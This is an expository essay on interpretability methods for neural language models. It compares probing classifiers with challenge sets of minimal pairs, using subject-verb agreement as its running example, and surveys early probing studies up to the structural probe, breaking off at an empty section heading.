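# Probing and Challenge Sets as Ways of Interpreting Neural Language Models

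## Two ways to find out what a language model has learned

A neural language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict words. It has millions or billions of numerical settings, learned in training, and none of them carries a label such as "noun" or "plural". Researchers therefore have to study what the model has learned about language indirectly, and since the late 2010s they have mostly used one of two methods. In *probing*, they train a second, much smaller model to predict a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, from the numbers that the language model computes before producing its output. With a *challenge set*, they write sentences that isolate the property and score the language model on its outputs.

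### What a language model computes

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

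The same probabilities also give a score to a whole sentence. One multiplies the probability of each word given the words before it or, since such products quickly become tiny, adds up the logarithms:

$$\log p(S) = \sum_{i} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $S$ is the sentence and $w_i$ is its $i$-th word. The total is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the sentence is under the model. Long sentences and rare words lower the score even when the grammar is good, which matters for the design of challenge sets.

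Models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. Most English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, so the difference rarely matters for short English examples.

The model's *layers* lie between the input and the probabilities. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each layer then takes the vectors from the layer below and computes a new vector for every token, called a *hidden state* or representation. The model converts the last layer's hidden states into word probabilities. Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020) write $f$ for the whole model and $f_l(x)$ for the output of its layer $l$ on an input $x$ in the slides of their conference tutorial, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*.

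Hidden states change with every input, whereas *parameters*, the numbers set during training, stay the same once training has ended. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a mechanism called attention passes information between the tokens of a sentence at each layer, so the hidden state for "bear" in a sentence about animals differs from the one for the verb in "bear the cost". The recurrent networks of earlier studies process a sentence one token at a time, updating a hidden state at each step.

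Language models also differ in which words they use to make a prediction. *Left-to-right* models, such as the GPT family, predict each word from the words before it, and are the most common kind in use today. BERT, which many of the studies in this field examine, is a *masked* model. It is trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. The hidden state at a given word can therefore hold information from later words in BERT, but not in a left-to-right model. BERT also does not give a sentence probability of the kind in the formula above. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, describes the usual substitute, which is to mask each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the true tokens. These totals can rank sentences for one masked model, but they are not directly comparable with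 the scores of a left-to-right model.

### Why nobody can simply look inside

Older language-processing systems gave analysts more to examine because their engineers often chose features that people could understand, such as word endings, parts of speech, syntactic categories or semantic relations. The system then learned how much weight to give each feature. In their 2019 survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass observe that one could in theory inspect those weights to understand the system better, but that this was doubtful in practice even for some older statistical models.

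Neural models mostly learn *end to end*. For each example in the training set, the training procedure compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts all the parameters a little to reduce the error. For a language model, the right answer is the word that appeared in the text. The procedure includes no grammatical labels such as "subject" or "plural". If matching verbs to their subjects improves predictions, training may well produce some internal arrangement that does the matching, but no engineer chose its location or form, and it may not be confined to one part of the network. Li explains that a single number in a word's vector usually means nothing by itself, and that what the vectors capture about meaning lies in their relations to one another.

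Early networks were small enough to study more directly. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to form the English past tense. They also analysed a version with only eight input and eight output units, which they could describe exhaustively. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained recurrent networks on artificial sentences and found that their hidden states clustered by lexical category. Belinkov and Glass trace several present-day methods back to this work, although models are now too large to describe exhaustively.

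### One sentence, two studies

English verbs agree with their subjects in number. Usually the subject is also the nearest noun before the verb, so a model could get most sentences right by copying the number of whatever noun came last. Belinkov and colleagues use an example in which this shortcut fails:

> The boy by the boats is smiling.
> \*The boy by the boats are smiling.

(Linguists mark an unacceptable sentence with an asterisk.) The subject is the singular "boy", but the noun next to the verb is the plural "boats". "Boats" is a distractor; Li uses the more common technical term, *attractor*. Such sentences are relatively rare in ordinary text, and people sometimes choose the wrong verb form in them too. They are useful because a model that has learned something about subjects should choose a different verb form from a model that has only learned to match the verb to the last noun.

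A researcher who takes the probing route starts by collecting sentences and labelling each with the number of its subject, singular or plural. Call the label $z$. The collection needs all four combinations (boy/boat, boy/boats, boys/boat, boys/boats), because otherwise the number of the subject and the number of the nearest noun would go together and the result would be ambiguous. She runs the language model over the sentences without changing its parameters and records a hidden state $h = f_l(x)$ from each, say the one at the last word before the verb. She then trains a *probe* $g$ to predict $z$ from $h$. A simple choice is a linear classifier,

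$$p(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1. Finally she measures the probe's accuracy on sentences that it did not see in training, and does the whole thing again for every layer. Suppose the probe scores 60 per cent at the first layer and 95 per cent at the eighth, where guessing would give 50. Then the subject's number is *decodable* at the eighth layer: a probe of this kind can predict it from the hidden states there, even with "boats" in the way. At no point has she looked at which verb the model would produce.

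The challenge-set route tests only the choice of verb. The researcher writes many *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect so that one is acceptable and the other is not, like the two above. She gives a left-to-right model the words "The boy by the boats" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. With BERT, she can mask the verb and make the same comparison while the model also uses the word "smiling". With either kind of model, she can instead score both complete sentences. The model passes an item if it gives the acceptable version the higher probability, and its overall score is the share of pairs it passes. Guessing would again score about 50 per cent. Here too she needs plural subjects with singular distractors, since otherwise a model that always gave "is" a higher probability than "are" would score perfectly. *A retrospective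 analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes minimal pairs as the most common way to evaluate language models' syntactic abilities.

Comparing paired sentences is more reliable than asking whether a single sentence is probable enough to count as grammatical, because a sentence's probability also depends on how rare its words are. In Li's examples, "Those narwhals come from Tuktoyaktuk" is grammatical but full of rare words, so a model may well give it a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The car are yellow". Both sentences in a pair contain the same rare words, so the effect of those words largely cancels out.

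Either score is evidence about what the model has learned only under further assumptions, and the two scores can disagree. For example, a probe might recover "singular" at every layer of a model that still gives "are" the higher probability.

### Where the division comes from, and what people call it

Belinkov and Glass sort the field into several themes in their survey, including the linguistic information that networks capture, visualisation, challenge sets, adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail) and the explanation of individual predictions. Within the first theme, they describe probing as the most common way to connect parts of a network with linguistic properties. They also point out that challenge sets are much older than current models. Machine translation researchers were already using test suites around 1990, and the practice revived in the 2010s after a gap of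 about two decades.

The two-way division took shape a year later. In July 2020 Yonatan Belinkov, Sebastian Gehrmann and Ellie Pavlick taught a tutorial at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the main conferences on language processing. They wrote in their *Tutorial Proposal* (2020) that the field still lacked a common framework, and they planned to draw mostly on the 2019 survey to supply one. They classed probing as a "structural" analysis and challenge sets as "behavioral" ones. In their closing slides, they call these "two broad approaches" to interpreting neural language-processing models and recommend a questionnaire for choosing between them. Interactive visualisation, the tutorial's third strand, mainly speeds up exploration and suggests hypotheses that the other methods can test.

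The two headings reflect a comparison with the study of human language, where a theory has to fit both physiological data, such as brain measurements, and behavioural data. Belinkov and colleagues argue that a claim about how a model works should likewise be consistent with both its internal states and its outputs. Structural data are much easier to collect from a neural network than from a person, however. A neuroscientist gets only partial and indirect readings from a brain, whereas anyone with access to a network can record every internal state at any point in the computation, as Li notes. These recordings can contain millions of numbers, which are still hard to interpret.

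Other authors have kept the division under different names. Li sorts the literature into "representational probes", which require access to the model's internals, and "behavioural probes", which treat the model as a black box. Teaching material has stayed closer to the tutorial. Huang, in *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, a 2025 guest lecture at Stanford University, still separates behavioural from structural methods, but calls challenge sets "stress testing". The structural group has grown, and Huang's list includes probing, feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output, and causal intervention, in which researchers change a hidden state and measure the effect on the output. Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, slides from a course at Boston University, introduces work on model internals by discussing the limits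 of behavioural testing.

Researchers still use both probing and challenge sets. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of work on syntax in language models, covers 147 probing studies and contrasts their results with behavioural ones. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies probes and minimal pairs to the same models.

The names "structural probe" and "behavioural probe" can mislead. In most of the literature, a *structural probe* is one specific method, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning published in 2019. It recovers the syntax tree of an entire sentence from the distances between the hidden states of its words. The tutorial lists this method as a milestone alongside probes for parts of speech, semantic roles and other properties, but its closing slides use "structural probing" for the whole structural analysis approach.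 The probe for "The boy by the boats" is part of structural analysis but is not a structural probe in the narrower sense, because it predicts a single label instead of a tree. Li's "behavioural probe" is a test of a model's outputs and does not require a probe in the sense of a trained classifier.

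## What each method must assume to reach its conclusion

In the agreement example, a probe recovers the number of "boy" from the eighth layer 95 per cent of the time, and the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". The researcher probably wants to conclude that the model has learned to find the subject of a sentence and uses the subject's number to choose the verb. To draw that conclusion from either measurement, she needs additional assumptions.

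### From a probe's accuracy to a claim about the model

Written out in full, the probing argument runs as follows:

1. A probe predicts "singular" or "plural" from the hidden states with 95 per cent accuracy on new sentences.
2. The labels capture the number of the subject, and not some other property that happens to go with it.
3. The model had already organised its hidden states by number, so the probe did not have to learn to work the number out.
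4. The model uses what the probe can decode.
5. Therefore, the model works out the number of the subject and uses it to choose the verb.

Only the first line is an experimental result. The premise about labels is easy to get wrong without noticing. In every sentence like "The boy by the boats is smiling", the subject is also the first noun, so the labels for the subject's number and the first noun's number are identical. High accuracy on these sentences cannot show which of the two the hidden states contain. A sentence such as "Near the boats, the boy is smiling" would separate them, because its first noun is plural and its subject is singular.

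The premise that the model organised the information is harder to check, because the words of the sentence already determine the label. A sufficiently powerful probe might learn to find the subject by itself, from a layer that only stores which words occurred. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) describes this as a problem of attribution, since good accuracy may reflect the model's hidden states or the probe's own learning. Control tasks, which give the probe random labels to learn, are one safeguard. Even a linear probe computes a weighted sum of hundreds of numbers, so the difference between reading information from the model and working it out in the probe is a matter of degree.

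Even a perfect probe does not show whether the model uses the number. Belinkov and colleagues point out that probing measures a correlation between hidden states and a property, with no direct link to the model's performance on its own task. A researcher who does not assume that the model uses the number can still conclude that the model organises its hidden states by number. If she also doubts that the model did the organising, she can conclude only that a probe of this kind can recover the number.

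Researchers also often argue in reverse, taking low accuracy to indicate that the property is not present in the hidden states, as Belinkov observes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method. This requires another assumption, that the probe would have found the property if it had been there. *DirectProbe* (2021) gives reasons to doubt this, because the type of classifier, its training procedure and its starting values can all obscure information that the hidden states contain.

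### From a challenge-set score to a claim about the model

The argument from a challenge set has a similar shape:

1. The model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability in most pairs.
2. The items isolate agreement, so a model cannot pass them by any other means.
3. The comparison of probabilities expresses what the model has learned about agreement.
4. The model behaves in the same way on sentences outside the set.
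5. Therefore, the model has learned subject-verb agreement.

The first-noun shortcut is also a problem for challenge sets. A model that matches the verb to the first noun scores 100 per cent on sentences like "The boy by the boats". Belinkov and colleagues list among the method's limitations that tightly controlled sentences are hard to design, and add that the test sets can contain artifacts of their own.

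Whether the score reflects the model's knowledge depends on how the researcher calculates it. After "The boy by the boats", a model might well predict "was" or "smiled", which are both grammatical, but a scorer who accepts only "is" would count them as errors. Toshniwal warns of this problem with hand-made test sets. Comparing only the probabilities of "is" and "are" avoids it, but the model may give both words very little probability. Another option is to train a classifier on top of the model to judge whether sentences are acceptable. However, the classifier itself may have learned the distinction, which is also the main worry about probing.

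Drawing conclusions about other sentences from a challenge set means generalising from a sample, often a small one. Toshniwal notes that writing items by hand often limits such tests to a few hundred examples. Developers can also overfit to a well-known challenge set, improving the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure.

Interpreting a model's failure requires a different assumption. If the model wrongly prefers "are", and the items and scoring are sound, then this model does not handle this kind of sentence. But researchers often want to conclude that models of this design cannot learn agreement. They must then also assume that the training text gave the model a fair chance to learn it. Belinkov and colleagues describe this difficulty as the question of whether to blame the model or the data.

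### What each method asks of the researcher

Probing requires access to the model's hidden states, which usually means having a copy of its weights. A challenge set requires only the model's outputs, but these must include probabilities. If a service returns only finished text, the researcher cannot directly compare the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair.

According to the questionnaires that Belinkov and colleagues filled in for the two methods, users of probing classifiers need to understand both the model and the problem domain, while users of challenge sets need to know the target phenomena but don't need to know anything about the model.

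Both methods depend on linguistic theory, but at different points. A probe needs a label for every example. A label like "singular" is uncontroversial, but to label a whole syntax tree, the annotator must first choose a theory of what such trees look like. A minimal pair in a challenge set needs only a judgement that one sentence is acceptable and the other is not, and speakers can often agree on that without agreeing on why. However, researchers still use theory to decide which pairs to write. For example, they put "boats" between "boy" and the verb to test whether the model makes the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun, which requires the concept of a subject.

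Researchers learn more about a model when it fails a challenge set than when a probe fails. If the model wrongly prefers "are" in a test sentence, the result shows how the model behaves, even if the cause is unclear. A probe's failure is evidence about that particular probe and shows little about the model.

### Combining the two results

A study that applies both methods to the same sentences can come out in four ways. Each outcome has several possible readings:

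| | The model prefers the correct verb | The model prefers the wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| **The probe recovers the number** | The model encodes the number and uses it. Or it encodes the number but chooses the verb by another cue. Or the probe and the model both follow a cue such as the first noun. Or the probe worked out the number itself. | The model encodes the number but does not use it for the verb. Or it uses the number wrongly. Or another influence, such as the nearby "boats", outweighs it. Or the probe worked out the number itself. |
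| **The probe does not recover the number** | The model encodes the number in a form or place that the probe cannot read. Or the probe's training went wrong. Or the model passes by a cue that the items did not rule out. | The model has not learned to track the number, perhaps because its training text gave it too little to learn from. Or the probe is too weak and, separately, the test hides what the model can do. |

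Two positive results support each other less when the same shortcut would produce both, as relying on the first noun would here.

A failed probe alongside correct verbs leaves fewer options than the table suggests, at least at the last layer. In a typical left-to-right model, the score of each possible next word is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state $h$. The comparison between the two verbs is therefore

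$$\log p(\text{is}) - \log p(\text{are}) = (u_{\text{is}} - u_{\text{are}}) \cdot h,$$

where $u_{\text{is}}$ and $u_{\text{are}}$ are the model's own weights for the two words (some models also add a constant). This has the same form as a linear probe. If the model picks the right verb for every item, then a linear classifier that perfectly separates singular from plural subjects on those items already exists, and a linear probe that cannot do so at this point has simply failed to find it. At an earlier layer or a different word, the model may not yet have brought the information together.

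A model can also choose the wrong verbs and still track a good deal of sentence structure. Suppose a test varies the number of the subject and of the last noun before the verb, with all four combinations of singular and plural equally common. A model that copies the number of the last noun scores 50 per cent, because it is right only when the two nouns match. A model that always finds the subject but picks the opposite verb scores zero, yet it must separate singular from plural subjects as well as a perfect model does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the general point with the example of a traveller who lines up a map of Toronto backwards and reliably gets lost because of the map.

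### When a hidden state counts as representing a property

Whether the model with the reversed verbs *represents* number depends on what the word means. In machine learning, every hidden state is a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for internal states that help to explain what a system does, so that one can say the system would have failed at its task if it had not represented the property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from this philosophical literature and turns them into tests for language models. A pattern of hidden states represents a property if:

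- it carries information about the property;
- the model uses that information to perform its task;
- a hidden state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

Probing supplies the test for information. The relevant quantity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state $h$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Z$:

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

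$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the subject's number before the hidden state is known, which is one bit if singular and plural subjects are equally common. $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. The probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$. If that error is 0.2 bits and $H(Z)$ is one bit, the hidden states carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A successful probe therefore guarantees that the information is present, but an unsuccessful one does not show that it is absent.

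The condition of use excludes information that is present but not used. Yetman's map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate. Harding would test for use with an intervention that reduces the information about grammatical number in a hidden state and leaves the rest alone, then check whether the model's output gets worse.

Researchers use the concept of misrepresentation to explain a model's errors. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This suggestion makes sense only if a hidden state can represent something false. In the agreement example, a model may choose "are" because its hidden state encodes "plural", which misrepresents "boy". Or the hidden state may correctly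 encode "singular" and the error may arise in a later layer.

Harding calls the three conditions building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a definition, although she thinks language-processing researchers could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice. She acknowledges that nobody knows how the later layers read the number from a hidden state. Her test of use therefore relies on a set of probes that could plausibly stand in for those layers, and she leaves open which probes belong in the set. This means the choice of probe affects the verdict on use as well as on information.

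A different objection concerns the model with the reversed verbs. Removing the information about number would improve its score from zero towards 50 per cent, so by Harding's test the model does not use this information, even though it determines every verb the model chooses. Harding lets the researcher specify the task, so she could reply that this model's task is to choose the opposite verb, but the researcher would first have to notice the reversal.

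Yetman argues against tying representation to success at all, as the philosopher Nicholas Shea does in an account that Harding also draws on. Yetman instead requires that the state carry information about a feature, that the system be able to exploit this information, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a causal role in that behaviour. Robust failure can meet these conditions, and Yetman adds no separate condition about misrepresentation. But behaviour is robust only if it would persist under small changes of circumstance, including changes that never occur. No finite test can establish this, just as results on a challenge set cannot establish how a model will handle sentences outside it.

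### Competence and performance

Linguists describe the gap between knowledge and behaviour using a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. *Competence* is a system's underlying knowledge, and *performance* is what it does when it applies that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Limits on memory and attention also make people stumble over long sentences whose grammar they know.

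Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should distinguish performance from competence. A machine can perform well without competence, as a model does when it passes an agreement test by matching the verb to the first noun. A machine can also have competence that its performance hides, as babies do. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Staring can reveal this knowledge because it does not require good motor control.

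Appeals to "competence" could excuse any failure. Firestone's examples suggest that researchers can guard against this by naming the constraint, removing it and testing again. Researchers once taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case only the vocal tract prevented chimpanzees from speaking. Nim learned some signs but never the syntax, which was better evidence of a real difference from humans than a failure to speak. A researcher who says that a language model "knows" agreement despite choosing "are" should likewise explain what is getting in the way and describe a test without that obstacle.

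It is less clear how well the distinction between competence and performance fits a neural network. A person's grammar and memory span are plausibly different things, but a language model uses the same parameters to store knowledge and to apply it. Firestone works mainly with image classification and grants that the distinction's theoretical status is debated even for people. Firestone also notes that performance constraints, especially on what input a system receives, can mislead studies of internal states, so looking inside the model does not settle the matter.

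Others have used the distinction to dismiss language models, arguing that they capture only patterns of usage and so can reveal nothing about competence. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, says this conclusion may be premature, because experiments that control a model's training data and intervene on its internal states could still constrain theories of human competence. Researchers also risk scoring models against an inflated idea of human ability, which Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls "anthropofabulation". People make agreement errors too, so the fair comparison is with their scores on the same sentences, not with 100 per cent.

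### Behaviour as the criterion

Judging a model by its behaviour is one way to avoid arguments about hidden competence. Belinkov and colleagues' tutorial gives four reasons for doing so. Behavioural analysis is neutral about theory, because a system can store grammar as symbols, neural activity or hand-built features as long as it accounts for the data. It replaces "squinting at the data" with objective criteria for what counts as representing something. It connects well with linguistics and other fields, which must account for the same data. Finally, it is practical, because it tests whether the model uses a feature correctly and not merely whether the feature is present.

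The criterion is objective only after someone has chosen the sentences and the pass mark. Running the test again will not settle a disagreement about whether 80 per cent is enough, or whether sentences with two distractors should be included.

The claim about use is also too strong. A correct choice of verb does not show that the model used the subject's number to choose it. Belinkov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, saying that a behavioural test gives little insight into how a model solved a task or why it failed. Harding allows for the more radical possibility that models have no internal representations of linguistic properties at all, in which case their behaviour would give an entirely misleading impression.

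How a model chooses a verb may not matter much to someone who only needs the verb to be correct. A model that finds the subject and a model that matches the verb to the first noun are equally useful when both nouns are singular or both are plural. In a sentence that begins "Near the boats, the boy", the second model would wrongly choose a plural verb.

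## How probing experiments work and what they found

The probe for the number of "boy" follows the same procedure as most probing studies. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers*, the researcher trains a probe $g$ to predict the label $z$ from the hidden states $f_l(x)$, tests it on examples held back from training, and compares layers or models. The labels can come from linguists, who annotate the inputs by hand, or from an automatic tagger or parser. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_g(z \mid f_l(x))$, which is small when the probe gives the true labels a high probability.

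A probe must be tested on examples it was not trained on because hidden states are so large. If each one has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can normally fit any labelling of a few hundred examples without error, even a random one. The words in the test sentences may also need to be new, since a probe that has memorised "boys" as plural will get "boys" right in a new sentence too. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) therefore kept the subject nouns in their training sentences out of their test sentences.

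### What to compare an accuracy with

An accuracy of 87.8 per cent, to borrow an example from *Probing Classifiers*, could be good or bad. The lowest baseline is the score for always guessing the most common label. For a more demanding baseline, researchers train the same probe on simpler vectors. These may be static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, or the hidden states of the same network with random parameters. If the random network does nearly as well as the trained one, training contributed little. For an upper bound, researchers use human accuracy, the best published system, or a model that they train specifically for the labelling task. (Control tasks check the probe and not the model.)

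Conneau and colleagues' results for subject number show how narrow the useful range of probe scores can be. Singular and plural were equally common, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A simple classifier that used only weighted word counts, with no word order, scored 68.9 per cent, although the subject nouns in the test were new to it. Other words often indicated the answer, since in 75.9 per cent of the test sentences the subject's number was also the more common number in the whole sentence. The labels came from an automatic parser, and one of the researchers checked 200 sentences and judged 88 per cent of the labels correct. They treat this figure as a reasonable upper bound, though a probe could exceed it by reproducing the parser's systematic mistakes.

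### Choosing the probe and the hidden state

A linear probe succeeds when a flat boundary separates the hidden states of the two classes. A *multilayer* probe adds one or more layers of its own between the hidden state and the label. With one such layer it computes

$$g(h) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $\max(0, \cdot)$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is one score per label.

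The extra layer lets the probe detect combinations of features that a linear probe cannot. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and another number does the same for the object. A linear probe can read off either number but cannot detect whether subject and object match, because the matching cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no straight line separates these points from (0, 1) and (1, 0). A multilayer probe can, but it may be computing a comparison that the model never computed, which is why researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be.

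A simpler option is the *difference of class means*. The researcher averages the hidden states of all training sentences with plural subjects to get $\mu_{\text{pl}}$, does the same for singular subjects to get $\mu_{\text{sg}}$, and labels a new hidden state plural if

$$(\mu_{\text{pl}} - \mu_{\text{sg}}) \cdot \left(h - \frac{\mu_{\text{pl}} + \mu_{\text{sg}}}{2}\right) > 0.$$

This amounts to choosing the nearer of the two averages. It is still a linear probe, but the two averages determine all its weights, so it is less prone to overfitting the training data. But if plural subjects happen to occur in longer sentences, the difference between the averages will partly reflect sentence length, which an ordinary linear probe can learn to ignore.

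The vector a probe receives depends on the property being predicted. To predict a word's part of speech, researchers use that word's hidden state, or the average of its tokens' hidden states if the model splits the word into several. For a relation between two words, such as "subject of", they can join the two words' hidden states end to end, as Belinkov and colleagues do in their tutorial. For a property of a whole sentence, they need a single vector that represents the sentence. With a left-to-right model, they often use the last token's hidden state, because it is the only one computed from every word.

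### Early studies of translation models

The first studies of this kind date from 2015 and used static word embeddings. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) instead studied the hidden states of a recurrent network for machine translation, to find out what syntax it had learned from sentences and their translations alone. They used linear probes for properties such as the tense of the main verb, and a more elaborate decoder to produce a complete syntax tree.

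In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) asked a similar question about word structure. They trained recurrent translation models on transcripts of TED talks, mostly from Arabic, German, French and Czech into English. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech, or a full tag with features such as gender and number. A linear probe gave lower accuracies but similar trends.

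In the Arabic-to-English model, the probe tagged 80.3 per cent of words correctly when the model treated whole words as units, and 93.7 per cent when it built word vectors from characters. Arabic marks the definite article with a prefix and many plurals with a suffix, so a word's characters help identify its tag. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew model, the advantage of using characters grew to 37.6 percentage points for words that did not appear in the training text.

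Two other results were less expected. The first of the models' two layers gave better tags than the second, even though adding the second layer improved the translations. The study suggests that higher layers mainly represent meaning, but an experiment that looks only at word structure cannot confirm this. In addition, a network trained to copy Arabic sentences reproduced new ones almost perfectly, yet the probe did worse on its hidden states than on those of the translation models. A network can evidently preserve the words of a sentence without arranging its hidden states by part of speech.

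### Sentence vectors, and what an average can contain

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, studied models that compress a sentence into one vector. Using 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia, they tested the vectors for three basic properties of the sentence: its length, the words it contains and their order. One set of vectors came from a recurrent network that learned to reproduce its input. For comparison, they made another set by averaging the static embeddings of the words.

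The length task had eight categories, and always guessing the most common one scored 20.1 per cent. With enough dimensions, the recurrent vectors reached between 82 and 87 per cent. The averages reached between 45 and 65 per cent, which surprised the researchers, because averaging seems to discard the number of words. They replaced every word with a random one, and accuracy dropped only slightly, so particular words were not the main clue. The likely explanation is statistical. If word vectors scatter independently around zero, their average shrinks as their number grows:

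$$E\left[\,\lVert \bar{w} \rVert^2\,\right] = \frac{E\left[\,\lVert w \rVert^2\,\right]}{n},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of $n$ word vectors. The average of twenty words is typically half as long as the average of five. The probe was decoding sentence length from a by-product of the arithmetic.

In the word-order test, the probe took the sentence vector and the vectors of two words as input and predicted which word came first. It reached 91 per cent accuracy with the largest recurrent vectors, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With averaged word vectors it reached 70 per cent, although shuffling a sentence leaves its average unchanged. The 20 points above guessing must therefore come from regularities of English that the probe learned in training, since some words usually precede others.

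Conneau and colleagues broadened this approach to ten tasks, with 100,000 training sentences for each. Besides length and word content, the tasks covered the depth of the syntax tree, the sequence of main phrases, the tense of the main verb, the number of the subject and of the object, swapped neighbouring words, out-of-place words and clauses in the wrong order. They compared three network designs under several kinds of training, and included some untrained networks. Averaged word vectors again did well on tense and number and scored well above chance on tree depth, but they scored only at chance on the swapped words, the out-of-place words and the swapped clauses. A good score on subject number alone would therefore be weak evidence that a sentence vector records structure.

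### Pairs of words and the order of BERT's layers

Sentence vectors became less central once models such as BERT supplied a hidden state for every word in context. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced *edge probing* for these models. The researcher marks a word or phrase, or a pair of them, and the probe predicts a label from their hidden states alone. For "boy" and "smiling", the label might be "subject". The probe only has to label the relation, not find which words belong together. Across four models, hidden states in context brought large gains over static embeddings on syntactic tasks, but comparatively small gains on semantic ones.

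Layers differed by task as well. In the translation models that Belinkov and colleagues present in their tutorial, lower layers were better for word structure and higher layers for relations between words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick looked for such an order in BERT in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). They trained a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded the gain $\Delta_l$ from adding each layer. The *expected layer* is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

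$$E[l] = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l}$$

Suppose the score is 70 with layer 0 alone and rises to 80, 88 and 90 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added. The gains are 10, 8 and 2, so the expected layer is (10 + 16 + 6) / 20 = 1.6. In BERT, parts of speech had the lowest expected layer, followed by syntactic parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language-processing systems ran separate programs for these tasks in much the same order, which explains the paper's title. An expected layer is an average, so two tasks can have different expected layers even if the model works on both across many of the same layers.

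### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe to test whether the hidden states contain a whole syntax tree, which correct labels for many separate pairs do not show.

They used dependency trees, in which a link connects each word to the word it depends on. In "The boy with boats smiles", "The" and "with" both link to "boy", "boats" links to "with", and "boy" links to "smiles". The tree distance $d_T$ between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Boy" and "smiles" are at distance 1, while "boats" and "smiles" are at distance 3 even though they are adjacent in the sentence. These distances determine the whole tree except the direction of its links, because two words are linked exactly when they are at distance 1.

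The hypothesis is that distances between hidden states reproduce the distances in the tree. Hidden states contain much besides syntax, so the probe first applies a linear map $B$, a matrix with $k$ rows and one column for each number in the hidden state, which can pick out the relevant part. For words $i$ and $j$, the probe subtracts one hidden state from the other, multiplies the result by $B$, squares each number and adds the squares:

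$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training searches for the single $B$ that brings these values as close as possible to the tree distances over all sentences $s$ in an annotated corpus:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \,\Big|$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by $|s|^2$ keeps long sentences, which have many more word pairs, from dominating.

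Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but did not establish why. Part of the reason may be geometrical, because squared distances can reproduce the distances in any tree exactly. If each link has its own axis, and crossing a link means moving one unit along its axis, then two words three links apart differ by one unit on each of three axes. By Pythagoras, their squared distance is 3. Ordinary distances cannot always match the tree. For example, "boy" is one link from each of "The", "with" and "smiles", which are two links from one another. To match those distances, "boy" would have to lie halfway between "The" and "with", and also halfway between "The" and "smiles". That would put "with" and "smiles" in the same place, when they should be two units apart.

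### From distances to a tree

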